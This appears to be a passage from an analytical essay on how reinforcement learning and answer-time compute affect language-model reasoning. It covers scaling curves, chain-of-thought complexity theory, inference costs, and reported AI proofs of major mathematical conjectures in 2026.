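Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, applied the same test to several of these explanations. They evaluated a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and a version they had trained with GRPO on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. RL had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%, and they tried to reproduce the gain by intervening on the base model while it generated answers.

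In these tests, Karan and Du's sampling method raised scores on MATH-500 by two to four points, but on AIME it did no better overall than always taking the base model's most likely token. Of the longer answers, 22% contained no final answer, compared with 12% under ordinary sampling. So for hard problems, RL must do something other than favour answers that are already likely under the base model.

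Next, Zhang and colleagues ran both models side by side. They used the RL model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, and the base model's choice everywhere else. The RL model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but pass@1 rose to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from RL.

The RL model nearly always began with "Alright", and making the base model begin that way recovered 35% of the gain. Using the RL model's choices at later points where the two models disagreed added another 56%. Using the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement recovered little of the gain, so the choice of token mattered, not only the end of random sampling. Rules for inserting words such as "Wait", which often precede a check, did not reproduce the benefit either.

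The base model wrote 96% of each solution, so it must already have had most of the knowledge and technique, which favours elicitation. But the answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the other 4% was about 250 choices per answer. An expert who stepped in 250 times during someone else's proof would have contributed a good deal to it. RL seems to have taught the model when to check a case or change direction, which is a large part of reasoning on a hard problem.

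The mixture also kept more variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5%, against 61.4% for the RL model, though it required running two models at every step. Some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found is therefore a side effect of current methods. Yao and colleagues report a similar result from changing the algorithm to update the model only on its below-average answers. The model improved while keeping most of the base model's diversity.

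### From small models to frontier training

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, usually trained on one set of maths problems. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, according to 机器之心, and its base models are far stronger. A stronger base model can solve many more problems at least occasionally, so RL has correct answers to reinforce on more of them. Training in more environments also makes it more likely that a skill learnt on one task raises the success rate on another. Both differences suggest that the small studies understate what RL can add to frontier models.

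Frontier tasks are also longer. RL that only raises a model's accuracy per step from 90% to 99% can make a 500-step task achievable, as in the earlier example. The model would then have a new ability to complete the task, even though RL had only sharpened its existing ability to do each step. Studies that use short competition problems and 256 attempts can't detect this effect.

On the other hand, some of the gains that people credit to RL at frontier labs may come from other sources. Labs can train a model on a larger model's solutions, much as Cai and colleagues did. Kaplan warns that if pretraining loss were limited, labs might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage.

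OpenAI could settle much of this for its own models by giving the base model behind o3 the same tools as o3 and, say, 10,000 attempts at each problem o3 solves, then having experts check the reasoning in any correct answers. Outsiders can't run this test because OpenAI doesn't release that base model.

### How the gains grow with RL compute

The steady rise with RL compute that Microsoft AI describes can't continue indefinitely on a score with a maximum of 100%. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues measured where the curve bends in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a set of experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

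R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, C is the RL compute, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. With a starting score of 20%, a ceiling of 60% and B = 1, the model scores 40% at C_mid. Ten times that compute brings it to 56%, and a hundred times to just under 60%, so the second tenfold increase adds only about 3 points. Near the middle, the curve looks like Microsoft's steady rise.

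Khatri and colleagues found that, with a good training recipe, they could use early results to predict the rest of a run that went up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Many of the design choices they tested changed how fast a run approached its performance ceiling but barely changed the ceiling itself, though some recipes had higher ceilings than others. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, and it passed the final score of an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. This is some of the clearest evidence that RL doesn't replace pretraining. A lab that keeps adding RL compute while keeping the model and tasks the same will run out of gains, and a better base model gives it room for more.

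Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that models also learn very little from each unit of compute used for RL. In pretraining, the model learns from every token of text. At a loss of 0.9, each token carries about 1.3 bits of information that the model failed to predict, so 10,000 tokens carry about 13,000 bits. In RL, a 10,000-token attempt is marked only right or wrong, which provides at most one bit, or 0.08 bits on average if the model succeeds only 1% of the time. The compute per token is similar, since in RL the model has to write the attempt and then learn from it.

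But some bits are more useful than others: many of pretraining's 13,000 concern details like the name a programmer gave a variable, while the verdict shows whether a whole line of reasoning worked. RL may not need much information if it mainly has to change a few habits, such as when to check a result, and the speed at which Du and colleagues' features changed is consistent with that. Ord's argument is stronger against the hope that RL will teach a model a large body of new techniques from scratch.

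The overall pace of AI progress is hard to reconcile with labs quickly reaching a limit on what reinforcement learning can add. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster that October. April was five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so reasoning models can't have caused the whole change unless the estimated date is off. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

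The records of individual companies provide slightly better evidence. In late 2026, nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, that OpenAI's models roughly doubled their pace of improvement in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once and then improved steadily. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic began using large-scale RL later, whereas others attribute its acceleration to coding agents that help with research. If nostalgebraist is right, RL raised the rate of progress and kept it there, which it could do only if labs kept adding new tasks, better recipes or stronger base models.

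Ord expects the gains from RL compute alone to be expensive. By his reading of OpenAI's charts for o1, raising its AIME score from 20% to 80% took either about 10,000 times the RL compute or about 100 times the compute at answer time. He also thinks RL mostly helps a model make productive use of a longer chain of thought, and improves it much less when the length of the answer is fixed. If so, much of the gain from RL requires extra compute each time the model answers.

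## What longer and parallel computation at answer time adds

Longer chains of thought, many separate attempts and teams of agents all use extra compute at answer time, but they fail in different ways. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) argues that accuracy figures are hard to compare unless testers state which method they used.

### Recognising a good answer

In a longer chain of thought, each step can use the earlier ones. The model can try a case, run into a contradiction and go back, within one answer. This works only if the model catches its mistakes more often than it makes new ones.

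Separate attempts don't build on one another, so a person or program has to pick the right one. The simplest method is a vote. If 40% of a model's attempts give the right answer and no single wrong answer gets more than 10%, a vote among 100 attempts will almost certainly be right. But if the same 40% are right and 45% give the same wrong answer, the vote will usually be wrong, and adding attempts makes an error more likely.

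Using a checker to choose among a model's answers can work better than taking a vote, but the checker has to be very accurate when correct answers are rare. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, about eleven of the 1,000 answers will pass, and ten of those will be wrong. This method suits formal mathematics because an automatic proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof. No comparable checker exists for a medical opinion or a research plan.

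A team of agents needs a task that can be split into parts. If 20 of a project's 100 hours of work have to happen in sequence, no number of agents will finish it in less than 20 hours. An agent or person also has to check each part before others build on it. Many METR tests include this kind of parallel work and checking on a small scale. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a 2025 podcast interview, METR's David Rein describes set-ups in which models propose several actions, review them and choose the best, for each of the 10 to 50 actions in a long task. The best public measurements cover single chains of reasoning and repeated attempts, so there is less evidence for claims about very large teams.

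How much extra compute at answer time helps depends on how good the model already is. With 16 attempts and a perfect checker, a model that succeeds 10% of the time per attempt reaches 81%. One that succeeds 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points, and one that almost never succeeds gains almost nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that extra answer-time compute is most valuable for a model that is competent but not yet near the top of the scale. For such a model, it can partly replace size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which smaller models beat larger ones on hard reasoning tasks because the researchers allocated answer-time compute well.

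### Why written steps can add something in kind

Today's language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers. To produce a token, the model passes information through each layer once. Each layer works on all the input tokens at the same time, so a transformer can do a great deal in parallel. But the number of stages in which one result can depend on another is fixed, even for longer problems.

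Theorists describe this limit with a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it at every input length, with a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. The gates compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which is true when more than half of its inputs are true. Multiplying two numbers is in TC⁰. If a transformer has a fixed depth and the precision of its internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length, it can solve only problems in TC⁰ when it answers at once.

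Written steps remove the limit because every token the model writes becomes input for the next. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much the number of steps matters for an input of length n.

| Steps before answering | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most what a computer can do with a working memory of about log n bits |
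| About n | Includes everything a finite-state machine can do |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, which covers most algorithms people use in practice. In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each written token records one step of the machine. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer adds up all past moves to get the position, finds the last time the head was there, and looks up what the machine wrote.

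The evaluation of arithmetic expressions is a good example. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, used arithmetic with remainders, so that every number stays small. Take (3 + 4 × (2 + 5)) × 2, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. A model that writes its steps does one operation at a time and copies the rest:

- (3 + 4 × 7) × 2
- (3 + 6) × 2, since 28 leaves a remainder of 6
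- 9 × 2
- 7, since 18 leaves a remainder of 7

Feng and colleagues proved that a transformer with five layers can do this for expressions of any length. Without the steps, no transformer of fixed depth can handle every length unless its width grows faster than any power of the length. This second result assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows slowly with the input. Nearly all complexity theorists believe this, but it is unproved. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every polynomial-time problem.

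If the assumption holds, written reasoning adds a kind of capability that a lab can't get by widening the network. This favours inference compute over model size, because a tiny network can solve the example if it can write many tokens.

The theorems show that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. Feng and colleagues tested whether it does by training small transformers on four tasks. Models that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while models trained on worked steps learnt the tasks and could handle longer inputs than they had seen. But the researchers supplied the procedure for those steps, whereas finding a proof is usually a search with no known procedure and may take far more than a polynomial number of steps. The theorems therefore support the claim that models can carry out longer reasoning much more than the claim that they can come up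 with new ideas.

They also concern inputs that grow without limit. Another theorem, by Chen and colleagues, needs no unproved assumption. But in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculates that for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the theorem guarantees failure only on prompts longer than about 10 to the power 10³⁴ tokens.

Kurtulush then tested whether written reasoning matters at ordinary lengths. Three open models answered the same questions either almost immediately, in most cases within 32 tokens, or after up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. The reasoning raised scores by about 60 points on two sets of maths problems and by about 3 points on MMLU, where recall is often enough. On a programming test, it raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 23 points and lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 29.

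One would expect that pattern if maths needs serial work and recall doesn't. But it doesn't test the theorems, because one of the maths sets has problems of only two to eight steps and the models have at least 28 layers. Models may also do badly when they answer maths problems immediately simply because the text they learnt from nearly always works through such problems line by line.

### Scores against tokens

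In OpenAI's 2024 chart for o1, accuracy on AIME rose by about the same number of percentage points each time answer-time compute grew by the same factor. Ord read the chart as showing a rise from 20% to 80% for a hundredfold increase in compute, or 30 points for each tenfold increase.

Suppose a company has 10,000 problems on that curve. Spending $1 on each gets it 2,000 correct answers, and spending $10 on each gets it 5,000. The extra 3,000 answers cost $90,000, or $30 each. Spending $100 on each problem gets it 8,000 correct answers, but the extra 3,000 now cost $300 each. Someone with one important problem might gladly pay $100, but the company probably wouldn't pay that for all 10,000. If it could multiply its compute by 2.5 each year, the growth OpenAI forecasts for 2027, and used all of the increase on longer answers to the same problems, its accuracy would rise by about 12 percentage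 points a year until the curve flattened.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord estimated how much of the success of reasoning models comes from these longer answers. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which he took to be its starting point. He drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths and used it to estimate that model's score at the older model's length.

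| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had estimated the share at about half, but Ord points out that their comparison model still wrote twice as much as the base model even with its thinking switched off.

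I think the shares are less informative than they look. The older model might have gained little from 30 times as many tokens, because RL is what makes such long reasoning useful. In that case the 28-point gain needed both the training and the tokens, and there is no right way to divide it between them. Either way, getting the 28 points requires generating the longer answer every time.

The most careful recent measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models released between April 2025 and April 2026 with far more tokens than testers usually allow. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the main runs they received feedback on whether each answer was correct. The last column below converts the average gains into points per tenfold increase in tokens.

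| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Tested limit | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

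The gain on TerminalBench is small mainly because its usual limit is already high, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. But on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, longer runs had nearly stopped raising scores. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test used only 12 of the benchmark's problems and the gain varied widely between models.

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while the newer ones generally kept improving as the token limit rose. The ability to use more tokens therefore seems to come partly from training, and a test with a low limit will understate what a new model can do. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models solved a wider range of tasks on all six benchmarks where they could test this. They counted a task as solved only if the model succeeded in at least two of five runs. This gives some support to premise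 3, that compute brings new reasoning abilities, but five runs are far too few to show that the older models couldn't solve the other tasks.

Their results on feedback show how much a good checker helps. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right and 9 when they weren't. Even the 9 points overstate the benefit to a real user, because the main scoring gave credit if any submission was correct, while a user has to know which one to believe. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. SWE-Bench Pro scores didn't fall, because models that found a correct solution kept it.

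The best way to divide a fixed number of tokens also varied by task. Several shorter attempts worked best on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where the model only has to answer a question. They worked least well on tasks where the model edits files or runs programs, presumably because each new attempt has to repeat the preliminary work.

### The o3 run on ARC-AGI-1

In a well-known result from December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored higher on ARC-AGI-1 when it used more compute at answer time. Each puzzle in this test shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that connects them and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 had scored 0% and GPT-4o 5%. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that the o3 preview scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

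The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens on 100 puzzles and the larger one 5.7 billion. Both used about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the larger run made about 170 times as many attempts but didn't reason longer in each. It raised the share of puzzles solved from 75.7% to 87.5%, a gain of only about 5 points per tenfold increase in compute. The much larger jump, from GPT-4o's 5% to 75.7%, came with the new model.

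Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the runs cost. ARC Prize first estimated about $3,000 per puzzle for the larger run. *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reported that ARC Prize then raised its estimate to closer to $30,000. ARC Prize's latest estimates, based on the price of o3-pro, are $4,560 per puzzle for the larger run and $26 for the smaller one. It paid people about $5 per puzzle.

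If the model has 100 billion active parameters, as in the earlier example, the larger run's 57 million tokens per puzzle would take about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. An H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed would need 32 hours and, at 1.09 kW, about 35 kWh, roughly what an American home uses in a day. The smaller run would need about 0.2 kWh per puzzle.

OpenAI never released that version. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that OpenAI confirmed the public o3 was a different model. The Decoder gives the public model's scores as 41% at the low setting and 53% at medium, both below the December result. A year after that result, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, according to an ARC Prize post that Willison quotes. ARC Prize calls this a 390-fold improvement in efficiency.

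Part of that improvement may come from lower prices per token, and OpenAI's later models may have had more practice on such puzzles. The preview had already been trained on 75% of the public training set. Still, the price of the same score fell from thousands of dollars to about twice the human price in twelve months, which weakens premise 4, that the reasoning needs the compute. ARC Prize also notes that a large ensemble of low-compute programs from a public contest could already reach 81% on another private set of ARC puzzles, although those programs did nothing else.

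ARC Prize similarly wrote that more compute for GPT-4 could not have produced o3's results, though it didn't test this, and that further progress depends on new ideas. A defender of the labs could reply that the expensive run showed what was possible and that the cheap model came out of a very large training programme. That is a reasonable defence of spending on research, but not of spending thousands of dollars on an answer.

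### Whether reasoning is becoming too expensive

The price of reaching a given score is falling, but the best models also use more compute than their predecessors. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord asks which effect is larger. He measures an agent's hourly cost, which is the cost of attempting a task divided by the hours a human would need to do it. His data come from a METR chart of time horizon against spending, on which a human software engineer costs $120 an hour.

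Each model on the chart has a task length at which its cost per hour of task is lowest, and beyond that point cost rises faster than task length. The lowest cost is about $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about $40 for o3. The models cost far more near their limits. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the cost of an attempt rises from about $10 to $240 while the task gets less than three times as long. o3 costs $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. It also fails half of the time on tasks of that length, so each success costs twice as much as an attempt, not including the cost of checking the work.

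Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord sees this as moderate evidence that rising spending drives part of the METR trend and that practical uses will fall further behind it. But his analysis covered only a handful of models, and he suspects that METR's estimated prices for the OpenAI models were several times too high.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* takes the opposite view. Longer tasks also take humans more time, so higher spending per task needn't be a problem. Suppose one model does a one-hour task for $3 and its successor does a four-hour task for $12. Spending has quadrupled, but each model costs 2.5% of what a human paid $120 an hour would. If the successor needed $60 instead, it would cost 12.5% of what the human would, and two more fivefold increases in that share would make a model more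 expensive than a person. Redwood Research counts only the second case as inference scaling, and suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind. It makes an exception for the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably used much more compute relative to human cost.

This is a good objection to anyone who looks only at total spending per task. It doesn't refute Ord, because his hourly cost divided by $120 is the same measure as Redwood Research's share of human cost. The two sides disagree about the facts, and Redwood Research has less evidence. Its charts use invented data to illustrate the argument, and it presents its view of 2025 as a suspicion. Ord uses real data, but he has few data points and their prices are doubtful.

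METR's own account is closer to Redwood Research's. In the AXRP interview, Rein said METR allowed agents about 8 million tokens per task, which on the longer tasks was at least ten times cheaper than paying a suitable expert. He didn't have exact figures, partly because providers charge less for text that a model has already processed. The comparison also depends on the task's length. At an average of $10 per million tokens, 8 million tokens cost $80, which is a twelfth of an engineer's pay for eight hours but a third of the pay for two. Rein's figure and Ord's could therefore both be roughly right, for different tasks and prices. Rein, too, expects very long tasks to become expensive as models learn to make use of more compute.

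On this evidence, Ord is probably right that a model's longest tasks are poor value when it first becomes able to do them, and Redwood Research is right that much shorter tasks can stay cheap as models improve. The ARC-AGI-1 prices suggest that the longest tasks may not stay expensive for long. If the cost of a given result fell tenfold a year, an agent that cost ten times as much as an engineer would match the engineer's price a year later. Ord has asked METR to chart hourly cost against release date. With accurate prices and many more models, that chart would show whether the delay is growing.

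## Whether models now solve problems that were out of their reach

In a September 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper in his field, though it could help a researcher who was stuck. A month later an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing papers with the solutions, which the keeper of the problem list had missed. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) rated some AI results as equal to papers in professional journals but still found no world-beating breakthrough among them.

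The breakthroughs started in May, when OpenAI's models disproved a famous Erdős conjecture. The models settled a Millennium Prize problem about fluids in September, and the company published 722 manuscripts on 6 October. Proofs of several of the best-known conjectures in mathematics and computer science followed in November and December.

These results support premise 3, that more compute produces qualitatively new reasoning, only if earlier models could not have achieved them in any realistic number of attempts.

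### The benchmark record

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. The best model scored about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between strong models.

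GPT-6 Astra also solved the one problem in the tier that no AI had solved before. Some model must already have solved each of the others at least once, so the last part of the rise was mostly a gain in reliability.

Humanity's Last Exam consists of about 2,500 expert-written questions from many disciplines. Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025 and reported a best score of 8%. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, but that model could use tools, unlike the earlier ones, so some of the gain may come from looking facts up or running programs.

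A saturated benchmark shows that models can answer questions of that kind, but it is weak evidence that they can do research, because someone already knew each answer and chose the question partly because its answer was easy to mark. OpenAI expanded its tests on open problems because its models had saturated its mathematics benchmarks, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

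### Four open problems

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about colouring the points of a network. Quanta Magazine's *First Big Steps Toward Proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) describes rules under which the colour of any point determines the colour of each point connected to it. For example, the rules for a triangle with five colours, numbered 0 to 4, might require each point's colour to be one higher than the previous point's, with 0 following 4. Going once round the triangle raises the colour by three instead of returning it to its starting value, so at most two of the three rules can hold.

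You can easily check whether all the rules in a network can hold together. You colour one point, follow the rules to colour the others, and try another colour if they clash. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard when a few rules have to fail. Under his conjecture, with enough colours, no fast algorithm can distinguish a network where 99% of the rules can hold together from one where fewer than 1% can, unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If the conjecture is true and P does not equal NP, no fast method can beat the standard approximation for many optimisation problems.

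Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that a proof in OpenAI's October release has a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. People then only have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Proofs of this type use a code, a redundant way of writing down an answer so that a few random checks will expose a wrong one. Moshkovitz wrote that the model used "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, instead of the familiar candidates, the long code and the short code. She still thinks there may be a more natural proof.

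Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that the formulas also differ only in their signs for larger tables. A computer can find the determinant of a 20 × 20 table in a few thousand operations, but the best known method for the permanent takes tens of millions, and each extra row and column roughly doubles that number. If the conjecture is true, no efficient method can compute the permanent using only additions and multiplications.

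Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP within hours of each other on 23 November. Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026) reports that Anthropic credits an internal version of Claude with finding the company's proof, writing the 70-page paper and producing about 73,000 lines of Lean, while its researchers helped with the presentation. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that three independently written checking programs accepted the Lean proof.

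*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. A lucky run at one company is therefore unlikely to explain the results. Tom Gur of Cambridge told *New Scientist* that the work goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had. РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* also quotes him calling the progress "unprecedented". Varun Kanade of Oxford was more cautious about what comes next and expects P versus NP to need new methods.

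The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. A cube has six faces in three dimensions, and getting from one corner to the opposite one takes three steps along its edges. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether the number of steps needed to get between any two corners is always at most the number of faces minus the number of dimensions, which is three for the cube. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only 5%. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that attention then shifted to a weaker claim, that some polynomial in the number of faces and the number of dimensions always limits the steps. Experts disagreed about whether it was true.

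An OpenAI model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture by constructing shapes on which the number of steps needed to walk along edges from one corner to another eventually exceeds any polynomial. The paper is 57 pages long, and its proofs were checked in Lean. The result matters for the simplex method, a standard way of solving planning problems that walks from corner to corner, because on such shapes even the best possible rule for choosing the next edge sometimes needs a huge number of steps. Mathematicians had already made a serious joint attempt on the conjecture. It was the subject of the third "polymath" project, one of 16 such open online collaborations counted by Kalai (2026) in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*.

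On 4 December, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing infinitely many counterexamples. Grigori Perelman had proved the original, three-dimensional conjecture in the early 2000s, but it was still an open question whether every space that matches a four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases.

According to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026), one of the papers builds the spaces with established methods and then computes their Khovanov homology, a quantity that smoothly equivalent spaces must share. Their homology differs from the sphere's, so the spaces are not smoothly equivalent to it. Ciprian Manolescu, a Stanford topologist, said the proof contains new ideas and draws partly on his own work. A computer has checked the main result in Lean.

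### In what sense the reasoning is high-level

| Result | Length | Difficulty | Invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games | Long, recursive argument | Open since 2002 | A new code, according to Moshkovitz |
| VP ≠ VNP | 70 pages, about 73,000 lines of Lean | Open since 1979 | Beyond existing techniques, according to Gur |
| Polynomial Hirsch | 57 pages | A group of experts had tried and failed | A new family of shapes |
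| Smooth Poincaré | Six papers in all | A major open problem for decades | New ideas on top of established methods |

Difficulty is the clearest of these. Able people had worked on each problem for years, with every reason to publish a solution.

A long proof is weaker evidence of a model's reliability if the model could have each step checked and retry the wrong ones. But OpenAI's models often wrote the argument first and formalised it afterwards. For the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical foundation for part of particle physics, they had a proof in ordinary language on 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October, according to a company statement in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. The model therefore had to keep a very long argument sound without a program confirming each line. It did much of the checking itself, and thezvi notes in *New Math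 from OpenAI* that a large part of its reasoning effort went into verification.

The checking isn't perfect. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that the day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that point, so those are the safest to rely on.

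The claim that models invented something new rests on expert opinion. Moshkovitz, Gur and Manolescu know their problems well, and all three found something new in the proofs, though they gave their views within days of seeing them. The new shapes in the Hirsch disproof are themselves an invention, but how original the method is is still an open question.

The evidence for transfer is weaker. The October release covers fields from number theory to mathematical physics, and several of the November results use one framework based on the geometry of tensors (many-dimensional tables of numbers), according to Root.cz. So the models can reuse a method on a different problem. But these results are all in mathematics, which has an enormous written record, and we can infer little from them about work that no program can check.

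### Whether earlier models could have done it

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported giving an older model thousands of attempts at these four problems, although such a test looks affordable. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the tokens needed to find all ten would have cost about $2,000, or about $200 per result, at the price of the company's Sol model. At $200 per attempt, 10,000 attempts at one problem would cost $2 million.

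OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the "millions of dollars", which works out to hundreds of dollars per agent.

Most of the October results took much less compute, on average the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that the company did not release the compute for each problem or the full prompts. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating that as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. His doubt is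 about how much compute and human help the model needed, and it doesn't affect proofs that Lean has checked. OpenAI has disclosed neither the compute nor the amount of human steering for the Hirsch disproof, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*.

There is some indirect evidence about earlier models. When OpenAI released the August results, its researcher Noam Brown wrote in a post that the company had tried other major problems without success and had solved no Millennium Prize problem. Thezvi quotes the post in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Five weeks later, a stronger model solved Navier–Stokes. Earlier models had also been tried on open problems for more than a year before the loss reached about 0.76.

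The permanent provides something closer to a before-and-after comparison. One measure of how hard it is to compute is the size of the determinant needed to express the permanent of an n × n table. The best lower bound on that size had grown like n². Aaronson lists a result from the October release that raised it to n³. VP ≠ VNP, seven weeks later, implies that no fixed power of n is enough. That is a very large step, though OpenAI may have changed the model, the prompt and the amount of compute in between.

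However, an AI user known as Sauers, quoted by thezvi, wrote after the October release that agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved some of the same problems. The unreleased model was therefore not necessary for those problems.

Premise 3 therefore looks true if current models are compared with those of 2025. OpenAI had plenty of opportunities to settle a major conjecture with its own models, and it is unlikely to have kept a success quiet. It is much less certain that the model behind the October release could solve problems that GPT-6 Astra could not solve in thousands of attempts.

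### Chosen successes

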